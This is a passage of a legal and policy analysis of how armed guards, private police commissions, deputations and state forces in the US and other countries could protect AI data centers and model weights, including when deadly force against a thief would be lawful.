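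Federal agencies have concentrated on their own defenses. Five departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, signed an agreement in November on testing and deploying counter-drone technology, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments did not publish the text, and an agreement among agencies could not exempt a private owner from federal criminal law.

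## Private employees with police powers

A license lets a private guard carry a gun at work but seldom gives the guard much more power of arrest than any other private person has. Some governments go further and give police powers to certain company employees. These employees are special police officers, though their title varies. North Carolina calls them company police, and Virginia calls them special conservators of the peace. Their powers usually apply only on named premises and only while they are on duty.

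### Who grants the powers

| | Who applies | Who grants the powers | Where they apply | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. special police | A company or person with property to protect | The Mayor | The named property | The term of the commission |
| North Carolina company police | A certified company police agency | The state attorney general | Property of the employer or its client, and pursuit from there | Until the next June 30, renewable |
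| Virginia special conservators | Any corporation authorized to do business in the state, or the owner of a place | A circuit court judge | Property named in the order, and pursuit if the order allows it | Up to four years |
| Railroad police | A railroad | A state | The railroad's property in any state | As the commissioning state provides |
| Special deputy US marshals | Usually a federal agency | The Marshals Service | Wherever the stated purpose takes them | Until a fixed date |

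Washington's special police system dates from an 1899 act, which the D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Special Police* cite as their authority. Under the Code of the District of Columbia's *Property of individual or corporation; compensation and regulation*, the company that requests a special police officer must pay the officer's whole wage. The officer must train before starting, on the job and in later years. The D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Appointment* limit the officer's authority to the place named in the commission, although another law allows arrests elsewhere after a fresh pursuit. Police powers do not by themselves include the authority to carry a gun. For example, the Code of the District of Columbia gives retired police officers who return to guard public schools the powers of special police, but not the authority to carry a firearm.

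North Carolina's *Company Police Act* requires company police to meet the same standards as state law enforcement officers, which means several hundred hours of basic training. They have the same power as city and county police to arrest people for felonies and misdemeanors on the property they protect. They may also follow a suspect onto other land during "continuous and immediate pursuit".

Only a hospital, a state institution or a corporation that provides on-site police services may apply to become a company police agency. A software company would therefore normally hire an agency. The agency must carry at least $1 million of liability coverage per incident. The attorney general must immediately revoke an officer's commission if the officer leaves the agency or breaks the act's rules. An officer whose commission is revoked for a violation may not apply again for three years.

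These property limits apply even when the client is a government. In 2001 the state attorney general's office considered a company whose officers had been policing the town of Newton Grove under contract. According to Ezel (2001), a site that summarizes attorney general opinions, the officers had no jurisdiction on the town's public streets.

In Virginia, a local judge decides whether to appoint an officer for a private company. Under the Code of Virginia's *Conservators of the Peace and Special Policemen*, the company must show that it needs the officer for "the security of property or the peace", and the officer must already hold a state registration. The local prosecutor and the sheriff or police chief may object. If the company meets the requirements, the judge must appoint the officer unless there is good cause to refuse, and must give the reasons for any refusal in writing. A prosecutor,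 sheriff, police chief or the state's licensing agency may later ask the judge to revoke the appointment.

The judge's order may let a trained conservator use as much force in a lawful arrest as a police officer could. It may also allow arrests after a close pursuit, but must then set a maximum distance for them. The judge can limit or forbid weapons. For good cause, one order can cover property that the company owns or leases in other named counties, which would suit an owner with several data centers. These provisions predate the legislature's 2026 revision of the law, which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

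### Abuses and reforms

Private police have a bad history in the United States. Pennsylvania let railroads have their own police in 1865, and mines and ironworks a year later. The state commissioned these Coal and Iron Police but let the companies decide how to use them, and the companies used them against strikers and union organizers. In February 1929 officers beat a miner, John Barkoski, to death near Pittsburgh. Governor Gifford Pinchot cancelled the commissions in 1931, and the legislature abolished the system in 1935.

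Virginia's reforms dealt with milder problems. In 1995 its legislature requested a study of special police powers, liability and training, which became the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study Of Specially Appointed Police Officers*. The state later abolished the separate office of special police and required conservators of the peace to register. Those who had not registered by September 15, 2004, lost their appointments. A 2015 reform raised the minimum training for armed conservators to 130 hours. Virginia now forbids nearly all conservators to display the word "police" on a uniform, badge or vehicle.

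In Washington, 27-year-old Alonzo Smith died on November 1, 2015, after special police officers restrained him at an apartment complex. The medical examiner ruled the death a homicide, but federal prosecutors brought no charges.

### Railroad police

A police commission from one state normally gives no authority in another, which is a problem for railroads that cross state lines. Congress addressed this in a law now at 49 U.S.C. 28101, which lets a railroad police officer commissioned by one state enforce the law in any other state where the railroad owns property. The officer may do so only to protect the railroad's employees, passengers and property, the cargo it carries, and people or material moving by rail that are vital to national defense.

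Railroad police officers receive their commissions from a state, and under federal law their powers depend on the state where they are working. An officer commissioned in Ohio who catches a cargo thief in an Indiana rail yard has the authority that Indiana gives its own officers. Federal regulations require the railroad to notify Indiana before using the officer there. The officer may generally act only on railroad property or in pursuit from it, unless Indiana law allows more.

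North Carolina exempts railroad police from the property limits that apply to its other company police. No federal law makes a data center guard's commission valid in another state.

### Special deputies of the US Marshals Service

The US Marshals Service, which protects the federal courts and hunts fugitives, can deputize outsiders as temporary federal officers. The Attorney General has delegated this power to the Service. Under 28 C.F.R. 0.112, the Service can deputize federal, state and local officers, private security employees who guard federal courtrooms, and anyone else the Associate Attorney General designates. The main account of how it uses this power is the *Audit of the U.S. Marshals Service's Special Deputation Authority* (2024), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

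Special deputies get their arrest power from 18 U.S.C. 3053, which allows marshals and their deputies to carry firearms and make warrantless arrests for any federal offense they witness, or for a federal felony on reasonable grounds. The Marshals Service can limit this authority to particular hours, places or purposes. The Office of the Inspector General found that the Service's policy had wrongly extended the "reasonable grounds" standard to misdemeanors.

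Most special deputy U.S. marshals are local police officers who serve on federal task forces. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, the U.S. Marshals Service also deputized 7,769 court guards employed by private contractors, giving them federal police powers. These guards protect federal courts under the Service's supervision, and their police powers do not extend to protecting their employer's own buildings.

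The Service's policy requires applicants to work for a law enforcement agency or another agency that the Justice Department has approved. They must have finished basic police training, worked for at least a year as an officer with general arrest powers, and qualified with a firearm. They must also agree to follow the deadly-force policy of either the Justice Department or their own agency. The Justice Department's policy does not allow an officer to shoot solely to protect property. The Deputy Attorney General's office must approve any deputation for a protective detail.

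Vague wording can defeat these limits. The Service deputized a unit of the Commerce Department to protect the Secretary and the department's "critical assets". In its training materials, the unit interpreted that phrase to include activities important to the economy, and claimed authority to investigate espionage, organized crime and money laundering. The Service ended the deputations in 2021 after a Senate committee reported on the abuses. A deputation to protect "critical AI assets" could allow similar overreach unless it named the buildings, objects and crimes it covered.

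### Elon Musk's guards

In February 2025 the U.S. Marshals Service deputized private bodyguards of Elon Musk, then the chief executive of Tesla and head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office. Four sources confirmed the move to CBS News, according to *Elon Musk's private security detail deputized by U.S. Marshals Service, sources say*, which also reported recent death threats against Musk. Rabinowitz and Wild report in *Elon Musk's private security detail gets deputized by US Marshals Service* that his guards had been limited in what they could do in Washington because he had no Secret Service detail.

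Emails and a memo later confirmed the reports. The U.S. Marshals Service released them in its *Fourth Interim Response to Freedom of Information Act Request No. 2025-USMS-000897* (2026), after a legal group sued for the records. The White House had asked for the deputations. In a memo dated February 7, 2025, the Service cited "significant and credible threats" and recommended a two-year term. The authority would be "valid only" for protecting the head of DOGE.

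On February 13 a senior official waived the usual requirements of basic police training and a year's police experience for a list of guards who did not meet them. Musk's guards did not belong to any of the groups named in the regulation, so they were presumably deputized under its provision for other people the department designates.

The memo's narrow purpose limits the case's value as a model for private sites. A deputized guard accompanying Musk could act as a federal officer to protect him, but had no such authority to protect a Tesla factory or a data center of Musk's AI company while he was elsewhere. The purpose also presumably lapsed when Musk left the government in May 2025. Raw Story, reporting on the released emails, found it unclear whether the Service had formally ended the deputations.

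Deputation can also expose the government to liability. On February 21, 2025, a Senate Judiciary Committee lawyer asked the Service what liability it would face "if something goes awry". The Office of the Inspector General had already warned that careless deputations could make the department liable for the improper acts of people it did not need to deputize.

### When a guard becomes a state actor

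Constitutional limits on searches, arrests and force ordinarily apply only to the government. A private person whose conduct counts as the government's is a state actor and is bound by the same limits. The leading case on private guards is *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964).

The Supreme Court has held that a person who has state authority and purports to use it is a state actor, even if a private person could lawfully have done the same thing. The case arose at Glen Echo, an amusement park outside Washington that did not admit Black customers. The park hired a guard, Francis Collins, through a detective agency, and the county sheriff deputized him at the park's request. On June 30, 1960, Collins, wearing a deputy's badge, ordered five Black protesters off the carousel and arrested them for trespass when they refused to leave. Maryland argued that he had only enforced a private owner's policy,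 as any guard could have done, but the Court reversed the convictions.

*Griffin* settles the easy case of a deputy who shows a badge and makes an arrest, but courts have had more trouble with guards who hold only some police powers. In *Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment* (2005), casino guards detained a 72-year-old woman who had picked up a five-cent token from an unattended slot machine. Michigan had licensed one of the guards as a private security police officer, with full arrest power on the casino's premises. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this made the guard a state actor. It allowed the customer up to $600,000 in punitive damages for an injury the jury had valued at $279.05.

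In *Wade v. Byles* (1996), by contrast, the Seventh Circuit held that a private guard in a Chicago public housing building was not a state actor when he shot a man during an argument in the lobby. The guard could carry a gun and detain trespassers until the police came, but the court thought these powers too close to a private person's. An armed guard with an ordinary license is therefore unlikely to be a state actor, while a North Carolina company police officer who makes an arrest almost certainly is.

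Whether constitutional limits apply also depends on the officer's role at the time. In *Limpuangthip v. United States* (2007), a university administrator searched a student's room while two special police officers stood by. The District of Columbia's highest court held that this was not a government search, because the administrator acted for the university and the officers played only a minor part. Virginia avoids some of this uncertainty because a judge's order must require every conservator to obey the federal and state constitutions.

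### Searches, lawsuits and force

If a private guard breaks open a locker without any official encouragement and finds a stolen drive, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, and prosecutors can generally use the drive as evidence. If a commissioned officer does the same, a court may exclude the evidence unless the search was reasonable. The company can still make bag searches a condition of entry. A commissioned officer who questions a suspect in custody must also normally give Miranda warnings first, or prosecutors may be unable to use the answers.

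A state actor can also be sued under section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights under color of state law, while a guard with no public powers faces only ordinary claims, such as battery or false imprisonment. In *Powell v. Shopco Laurel Co.* (1982), the Fourth Circuit, whose territory includes Virginia and North Carolina, held that a private employer is not automatically liable under section 1983 for a special police officer's acts. The plaintiff must trace the violation to the company's own policy or custom, and an order to chase every suspect could count as such a policy. The company can still be sued under state law, and both Virginia and North Carolina expressly preserve that liability.

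Police officers can often defeat section 1983 suits through qualified immunity, which protects officials who did not violate clearly established law, but company police officers may not have this protection. The Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), partly because competition already gave the company an incentive to do its work well. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court granted it to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for one investigation. A company police officer more closely resembles the prison guards, because the officer has private supervisors and an employer that profits from the work.

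The commission also restricts when a guard may shoot, because *Garner* binds state actors and does not let them kill merely to stop an escape. Texas property law sometimes lets an ordinary guard shoot a fleeing night thief. If a guard commissioned as a police officer did the same, the Texas defense might still protect the officer from a state murder charge. It would not defeat a section 1983 suit, and federal prosecutors could bring charges if they could prove that the officer willfully violated the thief's rights.

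### Off-duty police

Most companies that want a guard with police powers hire an off-duty police officer. The officer's department must usually approve the job, and many departments let officers wear their uniforms and carry their service weapons. The company does not need to obtain a police commission. The officer is already fully trained and, in most places, can make arrests beyond the company's property.

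When off-duty officers use those powers, they are usually state actors. In *Abraham v. Raso* (1999), an off-duty New Jersey officer working as a shopping mall guard shot and killed a suspected shoplifter as he drove away. She said she had feared the car would hit her. The Third Circuit found that she had acted under color of state law because she was in uniform and had ordered him to stop. It sent the excessive force claim to trial because a jury could find that she was not in the car's path when she fired.

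The officers also still have a duty to the public, so a department may recall them during an emergency, perhaps the one threatening the site. Few would train regularly with the company's other guards. A department can also lose control of the work. In 2011 the Justice Department reported that private jobs were a major source of corruption in the New Orleans police, in part because officers arranged the work themselves and could supervise their own superiors. The city created a civilian office to assign the jobs and handle the payments.

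### The intruder and the drive

A police commission would help a private data center guard most if an unarmed intruder ran for the fence with the company's drive. An ordinary guard in Arizona who arrests the intruder risks a lawsuit if no felony has in fact occurred. A company police officer in North Carolina needs only probable cause, and may chase the intruder across the road and make the arrest there. A Virginia conservator could also chase and arrest the intruder within the distance the judge had set. None of them could shoot the intruder merely to save the drive.

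The officer may search the intruder and take the drive, but faces a limit on examining its contents that an ordinary guard does not. *Riley v. California* (2014) generally requires police to get a warrant before looking through an arrested person's phone, and courts would probably apply the same rule to the intruder's own drive. If the officer plugged it in to see whether it held model weights, or asked a company engineer to do so, a court might exclude what they found. An engineer acting for the company without the officer's involvement would not raise that problem. If the company waited for a warrant, it would not know in the meantime what the intruder had taken.

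The commission could add a right to shoot an intruder who had fired at someone, dropped the gun and run. In many states, an ordinary guard could no longer use deadly force at that point. *Garner* would let an officer use it to stop the escape, and a Virginia judge's order can give a conservator the same latitude as police. North Carolina is stricter. Its arrest law allows deadly force only if the suspect is escaping with a deadly weapon or presents an imminent threat of death or serious injury unless officers catch him without delay. In either state, an officer could justify firing only by the danger the intruder posed to people, not by the value of the weights.

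Arrest is a better response than force when an employee copies the weights without breaking in. Stealing a trade secret is a felony in North Carolina, so a company police officer with probable cause could arrest the employee without having to prove trespass or the theft of a physical object.

A police commission would probably not allow a company's officer to carry a new machine gun. The federal ban on new machine guns exempts those held under a state's authority, but a state that lets a company's employee make arrests has not authorized the company to own machine guns.

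## Armed private guards outside the United States

In most American states, a company that wants armed guards needs licensed people and money to train them. Elsewhere it often has to convince an official that the site needs guns, and some countries do not let companies arm their own guards. Some governments instead provide police or soldiers, sometimes at the owner's expense, or give public powers to private guards at designated sites.

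| Country | May a private guard carry a gun? | Main statutes | Armed protection at the most sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Almost never on land | Firearms Act 1968; Private Security Industry Act 2001 | Civil Nuclear Constabulary and other police |
| Japan | No | Firearms and Swords Control Act 1958; Security Services Act 1972 | Police |
| Germany | If guarding an endangered person or site requires it | Weapons Act, section 28; Trade Regulation Act, section 34a | Private guards, backed by police |
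| France | If there is an exceptional risk to life | Internal Security Code | Gendarmes at nuclear power plants |
| Sweden | With official permission | Protection Act 2010; Security Companies Act 1974 | Protective guards, police or soldiers |
| India | With a firearm license | Arms Act 1959; Private Security Agencies (Regulation) Act 2005 | Central Industrial Security Force |

### The bans in Britain and Japan

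In Great Britain, section 5 of the *Firearms Act 1968* makes it an offense to possess a "prohibited weapon" without authority. The category includes machine guns, almost all handguns and most self-loading rifles, so it covers nearly every weapon an armed guard would want. The Home Office (the interior ministry) decides who may have such a weapon in England and Wales, and the Scottish Government decides in Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own firearms law.

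A company could apply for bolt-action rifles instead, which need only a certificate from the local police. According to the Home Office's *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2026), applicants must show a "good reason", which generally means regular, legitimate use for work, sport or leisure. The police would refuse an application to guard a building, even though guarding is work, because the Home Office has long held that firearms are not an acceptable way to protect people or premises.

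Whether private guards in the UK may carry guns depends largely on government policy. On UK-registered ships, the government lets approved security companies carry firearms, including prohibited weapons, in exceptional circumstances where armed guards would reduce the risk to those on board. A minister could in principle authorize guns for a data center's guards under the same section of the law, without a new act of Parliament. No British government has shown any wish to do so.

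The Private Security Industry Act 2001 requires guards who work for security contractors to hold a license, which depends on training and a criminal record check. Most in-house guards do not need one. The license does not give guards any power of arrest or right to a weapon.

Japan's ban is stricter. The Firearms and Swords Control Act reserves handguns for police, soldiers and a few others, and allows private individuals to have long guns for purposes such as hunting and target shooting. The Security Services Act gives guards no special authority, and each prefecture's public safety commission restricts the batons and other protective equipment they may carry. Armed police protect Japan's nuclear plants.

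### Hiring the Civil Nuclear Constabulary

Britain's main armed force for guarding industrial sites is the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a police force that protects civil nuclear plants and material. Plant operators host its officers but do not employ them. The nuclear regulator, ONR, has guidance for its inspectors on assessing how well an operator supports the force.

Section 307 of the Energy Act 2023 lets the Civil Nuclear Constabulary protect places, people or materials for "any person", so a private AI company could become a client. Its governing body, the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, must apply to the Secretary of State, who may consent only if the service is in the interests of national security, would not harm the force's nuclear work and is reasonable in all the circumstances. Consent lasts at most five years, and the minister may withdraw it earlier. The authority must publish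 the client's name, but the minister can keep the location secret.

If the minister consents, officers have the full powers of a constable at the site. The client signs an agreement with the authority but does not command the officers, who answer to their chief constable.

Clients can expect to pay for the force's services. According to a ministerial answer reposted by the campaign group Salisbury CND in *Armed Police* (2025), charges to nuclear site companies for 2024/25 were £57.9 million for nuclear energy, £80.4 million for waste and decommissioning and £6 million for other nuclear sites. The government also had a reason to find the force more customers. Outside work would help it keep its specialists when demand from the nuclear industry falls, according to the *Energy Security Bill factsheet*.

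The Civil Nuclear Constabulary promises less to its non-nuclear clients than to nuclear sites. Its *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* (2026) commits officers at nuclear sites to defend the site, deny attackers access and recover anything seized. At the four non-nuclear sites it has guarded since April 2025, including the gas terminals at Bacton, Easington and St Fergus, the force promises to deter attacks with visible armed patrols "within existing resources" and to respond in support of local police. An AI company that bought the non-nuclear service would have armed officers on site, but no promise that they would hold a server hall against a determined attack.

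### Narrow licenses in Germany and France

A German security firm can obtain guns for its guards under section 28 of the Weapons Act if it shows that it has, or will have, contracts to protect an endangered person or site and that the work requires firearms. The same rule covers a company's in-house guards. The firm holds the permit, and the authorities must approve each guard before the firm hands over a weapon. The guard may carry it only while working on such a contract.

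Operators of German nuclear sites employ or hire armed private guards as part of the protection that Germany's Atomic Energy Act requires. Guards and barriers have to delay attackers until the police arrive. The guards' role is therefore closer to what the NRC has proposed for American reactors that rely on outside police than to the present American rule, which requires a plant to be able to defeat the attack itself. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, but stores of spent fuel still need protection.

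The owner of an AI data center could also use section 28 if they persuaded the authorities that the site was endangered. The guards would gain no public powers. Under the Trade Regulation Act, they have the rights that everyone has, such as self-defense, plus the rights of possession that the client delegates to them.

France's internal security code, the *Code de la sécurité intérieure*, treats armed guarding as a separate activity, which firms may provide only where circumstances expose the guards, or people in the guarded place, to an exceptional risk to their lives. Parliament created this category after a series of terrorist attacks, in *LOI no 2017-258 du 28 février 2017 relative à la sécurité publique* (Journal officiel, 2017). According to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the new activity was tightly controlled and the code already had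 a provision on arming ordinary guards. A firm needs specific authorization for this work, and the prefect, who represents the national government in each département, decides whether to approve the assignment.

The value of model weights would not satisfy the French test on its own. A company would have a stronger case with evidence that someone might attack its staff, such as threats or a plot against a similar site. A German company could also rely on the danger to the site.

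### Sweden's protected sites

An ordinary Swedish security guard has the same powers as any private person, according to *Ordningsvakt* (2019), a briefing from Nacka kommun, a municipality near Stockholm. A guard has different powers when working as a protective guard (*skyddsvakt*) at a place the state has designated as a protected site (*skyddsobjekt*) under the Protection Act of 2010.

The act aims to prevent sabotage, terrorism, espionage and aggravated robbery. County administrative boards designate most of the civilian sites it protects, and the armed forces designate many of the military ones. The categories include facilities for energy, water, transport and electronic communications. Regeringen's bill *Skyddsobjekt och obemannade farkoster* (2019) added others, such as sites for postal services, emergency alarms and essential food supplies. A data center that carries important communications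 could plausibly qualify. One that only trains AI models would be less likely to qualify, unless it trained them for the defense industry or another listed purpose.

Designation closes the site to the public, so the board cannot grant it just because the owner asks. The Swedish government explained in its bill for the 2010 act that the authority must weigh the need for protection against opposing interests, and that limits on constitutional rights may go no further than necessary.

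Under the current text of section 9 of Sweden's Protection Act, in effect since August 1, 2026, police, military personnel or other specially appointed people may guard a protected site. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i skyddslagen (2010:305)* (2026), the official publication of the change, calls all of these guards except police officers protective guards. A separate law on military cooperation also allows foreign soldiers to guard these sites in some cases, but they are not called protective guards.

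A protective guard can therefore be an employee of a private security firm. The state trains and approves the guard for the role, the firm directs the daily work, and the site's owner normally pays. At the site, the guard may demand identification, search people and vehicles, turn people away and detain them briefly. The guard may also arrest people suspected of the crimes the act is meant to prevent, as a police officer could. The guard may carry a firearm where the work requires it.

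The list of crimes affects how a guard can respond to the theft of model weights. An intruder who copies a model for a foreign state might be committing espionage under Swedish law, but only if disclosing the information could harm Sweden's security. An intruder working for a competitor is probably committing only theft, so the guard could remove or briefly detain him but could hold him for theft only under the ordinary law on private arrests.

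Uppsala kommun's *Yttrande över betänkandet Några frågor i skyddslagstiftningen* (2018) describes an official Swedish inquiry into whether protective guards needed more power against drones. The 2019 bill covered unmanned craft as well as new kinds of site. In the United States, by contrast, no private guard may disable a drone.

### Shooting a thief under European law

In all the European countries discussed here, the European Convention on Human Rights limits when state agents may kill. Under Article 2, the force must be "absolutely necessary" to defend a person from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), military police shot and killed two unarmed conscripts who had escaped from custody. The European Court of Human Rights held that officers may not fire at a fugitive who they know poses no threat and is not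 suspected of a violent offense, even if he will otherwise get away. This rule is close to the one in *Tennessee v. Garner*, and a European police officer who shot an unarmed intruder running off with a drive of model weights would violate Article 2.

Private guards' defenses come from each country's criminal code, and the codes differ a good deal on property.

In France, article 122-5 of the penal code permits necessary and proportionate acts to stop a crime against property, but expressly excludes intentional killing. A 2017 law lists circumstances in which police and gendarmes may fire when absolutely necessary, in some cases after two shouted warnings, but that list does not cover private guards.

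Germany's self-defense rule is the most permissive of the three. Section 32 of the criminal code allows whatever defense is necessary against a present, unlawful attack on any legally protected interest, including property. Courts treat a theft as a present attack while the thief is still escaping with the goods. Unlike the Texas statute, the section does not mention tangible objects, so it may cover a thief who copies a company's secrets onto his own device. Courts withhold the defense if the harm is grossly out of proportion to the interest at stake, as when someone shoots a child who is stealing fruit. It is not known how they would weigh the theft of a frontier model. Scholars disagree about whether the European Convention forbids private people from killing to protect property, although the prevailing German view is that Article 2 binds only the state.

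A guard in Germany who shot the unarmed thief would therefore have an argument that a guard in France lacks. The German guard would still have to show that a milder measure, usually a warning shot or a shot at the legs, would not have worked.

Swedish law also extends self-defense to attacks on property. An act of self-defense is a crime only if it is "manifestly unjustifiable" in view of the attack, the importance of what the attacker threatened and the other circumstances. A court could consider the value of the weights, but it would very probably still convict a guard who deliberately killed an unarmed thief. In England and Wales, force used to prevent a crime must be reasonable in the circumstances. A jury would be very unlikely to accept a fatal shot fired only to stop the theft of a drive.

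### India's paid state guards

India has gone furthest in making a state force available to private companies. The Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), an armed force of the national government, guards airports, power plants and other installations. According to Home Minister Amit Shah's website, it guarded 361 installations in 2026, including 70 airports.

Section 14 of CaseMine's *The Central Industrial Security Force Act, 1968* (1968), which includes later amendments, sets out how the force can be posted at a private site. The company's managing director sends a request showing why the site needs protection. The force's director-general decides whether to send guards and how many, subject to any general directions from the government. The director-general may withdraw them after informing the company, and the company can end the arrangement with three months' notice.

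The act defines an industrial undertaking to include any trade, business or service that Parliament may regulate, so an AI data center could apply for CISF protection without a change in the law. The force has already guarded a software company, Infosys. The Quint reported about a decade ago that 1,128 CISF personnel were protecting eight private organizations, and that more than a third of the personnel were at Infosys sites.

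Owners pay the full cost of protection by India's Central Industrial Security Force (CISF). When the government opened the force to private companies in 2009, it charged them the same rates as state-owned firms, including salaries, vehicles and weapons, according to Business Standard's *Pvt sector to pay same as PSUs for CISF cover*. The Quint put the average cost for the eight organizations in 2015–16 at 310,000 rupees per person. The government justified the change by citing the growing threat from terrorists and the private sector's contribution to the economy, according to the statement of reasons on Indian Kanoon.

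A company that pays for guards from the force also gains some control over them. The director-general commands the whole force, but the officer in charge at a site works under the "general supervision, direction and control" of the company's managing director, unless the government or the director-general directs otherwise. A British company that hired the Civil Nuclear Constabulary would have no comparable power.

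CISF members at a private site have the same powers as at a government site. They may arrest someone without a warrant for assaulting an employee or a member of the force, or on reasonable suspicion of a serious offense involving the site's property. They may remove trespassers, and members above a set rank may search a suspect when waiting for a warrant would let him escape or hide evidence. They must hand anyone they arrest to the police without unnecessary delay. Because reasonable suspicion is enough for an arrest, a member who stops an innocent contractor carrying a drive faces much less legal risk than an Arizona guard who relies on citizen's arrest.

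Under the act, a member who proves that a competent authority ordered the conduct at issue is also not liable for it, even if that authority exceeded its jurisdiction. Anyone bringing a case must do so within three months and give a month's notice. It is unclear whether a company's managing director could count as a "competent authority." If so, a private executive's order could shield an armed state officer from a lawsuit or even prosecution.

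The CISF act does not say when members may shoot. The general rules are in the criminal code of 2023, the *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita*, and are close to those of Texas. Anyone may kill to stop a person from breaking into a building between sunset and sunrise, including a building used to store property, if no lesser harm would be enough. This right lasts only while the intruder is inside. Once he leaves, deadly force is lawful only if the theft gives reason to fear death or serious injury. The power of arrest never justifies killing someone who is not accused of a crime punishable by death or life imprisonment.

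India also has licensed private guards, some of them armed, and private and government security are beginning to mix. Whalesbook's *CISF To Centralize Airport Data; To Boost Seaport Security*, a financial news report, describes a "hybrid" model in which private assistants trained by the government's Central Industrial Security Force (CISF) do routine work while the force's own members take the dangerous posts. According to the report, about 2,500 assistants have been trained so far.

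The Indian state of Chhattisgarh is setting up an industry-funded security force based on the Central Industrial Security Force (CISF) Act, according to The Hitavada's *Chhattisgarh’s SISF to run on industry-funded deployment model*. In Maharashtra, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, replaced private guards at its primary data center with personnel from a state security corporation after security audits recommended the change. Although the bank is a public body, the change shows that Indian officials already consider data centers suitable places to post state guards.

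### Where companies are building large AI data centers

The United Arab Emirates is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States and China, a campus in Abu Dhabi whose planned users include OpenAI. Private guards in the country need government licenses and are generally unarmed, and a 2019 federal law restricts the possession of weapons. The Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority, a military body, guards vital installations, including the Barakah nuclear plant. The government decides whether the authority protects a particular data center, and the owner has no published right to demand it. Defending against the drone strikes of March 2026 was a job for the country's air defenses rather than for guards.

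The UAE's criminal code appears to let people kill in legitimate defense against certain felonies, including theft serious enough to be a felony. The danger must be immediate, there must be no time to turn to the authorities, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. An unarmed thief acting alone would probably commit only a misdemeanor, in which case the exception would not apply. The larger difficulty for a foreign company is that soldiers' orders at sensitive sites are not public, so the company may not know in advance when the soldiers guarding its weights would open fire.

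In 2025, the investment company Aker and the data center developer Nscale announced a large AI site near Narvik, in the far north of Norway. Norwegian security guards do not carry firearms, so only police officers and, if the authorities deploy them, soldiers could lawfully shoot there. Under the Security Act of 2018, ministries designate objects and infrastructure that matter to national security. The owner of a designated site must protect it to a set standard, and the authorities can plan to send police or units of the Home Guard, the military's local defense branch, in a crisis. Those units arrive when the threat level rises, so a burglary at any other time would be over before they reached the site. Protection against burglary therefore depends mainly on locks, walls and alarms.

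Norwegian self-defense law covers property as well as people, but the response must not clearly exceed what is justifiable given the danger of the attack, the interest at stake and the attacker's guilt. This rule would not ordinarily excuse killing an unarmed burglar, and an unarmed guard would seldom be able to do so.

Britain is also expanding its data centers quickly. *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists a £10 billion campus planned at Blyth in northeast England and a £22 billion Microsoft program that includes the country's largest supercomputer. The government has classified data centers as critical national infrastructure, according to The Stack's *Data centres classified as critical national infrastructure*, but that status does not bring armed guards. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's list of protected sites for 2026/27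 includes no data centers, so an intruder at one would meet unarmed private guards, and armed local police would arrive some minutes later.

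## Federal authority already available to a private AI site

Under existing law, federal agencies have several ways to post armed people with arrest powers at a site they want to protect. An AI company cannot use any of them on its own, because a federal official has to act each time. Most of the relevant laws also require some federal property, contract or duty at the site.

### Privately owned weights under section 161k

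An AI company that owns a data center on private land and keeps its own model weights there might ask the Department of Energy (DOE) to arm its guards under section 161k. DOE could easily find that this served the common defense and security, because the Trump administration treats a lead over China in AI as a top national security priority, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The company would have more trouble meeting the section's other conditions, which require a DOE contractor or subcontractor, a facility "owned by or contracted to the United States" and "property under the jurisdiction of the United States".

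The broadest reading of the last phrase covers everything on American soil, since federal law applies to all of it. But Congress would have had little reason to write a phrase that excluded nothing in the country. A somewhat narrower reading covers property that a federal agency regulates. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, then announced in May that it would rescind them. If such a rule were enough, the phrase would also cover export-controlled machine tools and computer chips.

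The most natural reading covers property that a federal agency controls, whether or not the government owns it. A company's instrument on loan to a national laboratory would qualify. Congress seems to use "jurisdiction" this way elsewhere in the Atomic Energy Act, in a trespass provision that lists places under the agency's jurisdiction alongside places in its administration or custody. When Congress wanted to cover private companies' property, in section 161A, it referred to property that a licensee owns or possesses. On this reading, section 161k does not cover weights that a company trained with its own money and stores in its own building, however important they are to the country.

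### Adding a government contract

Section 161k lets DOE and the NRC arm the guards of their own contractors. The contracts that the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, do not satisfy it because they are with a different agency.

DOE's authority to arm guards also depends on the purpose of its contract with the company. If DOE's scientists only use the company's model over the internet, the company is a contractor, but its data center is not contracted to the government in any ordinary sense and holds nothing that the government controls. If the company instead ran a separate server hall for DOE under contract, DOE would control the copy of the model in that hall and could probably authorize guards to carry firearms while protecting it.

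Those guards would have narrower authority to arrest than to carry guns, because the arrest power depends mostly on whether the United States owns the property involved. If DOE owned the servers and drives in the hall, a guard could arrest an intruder who took one. If the intruder took an identical drive from the company's own hall next door, the guard would need state law to make the arrest. Ownership would still decide this if both drives were kept in one vault.

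DOE could instead hold the weights itself. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Armed protective force officers already guard the laboratory. A thief who removed a drive from the machine would be stealing government property, no matter who owned the file on it. This is the simplest way to bring a private model within section 161k. But the company would have to give the government physical possession of a copy, and DOE's rule on deadly force does not list weights among the things officers may shoot to protect.

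### Classified work and security clearances

The government generally cannot classify a company's model just because it is dangerous. Under the executive order on classified information, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model trained for DOE on secret data could qualify, but a commercial model ordinarily would not.

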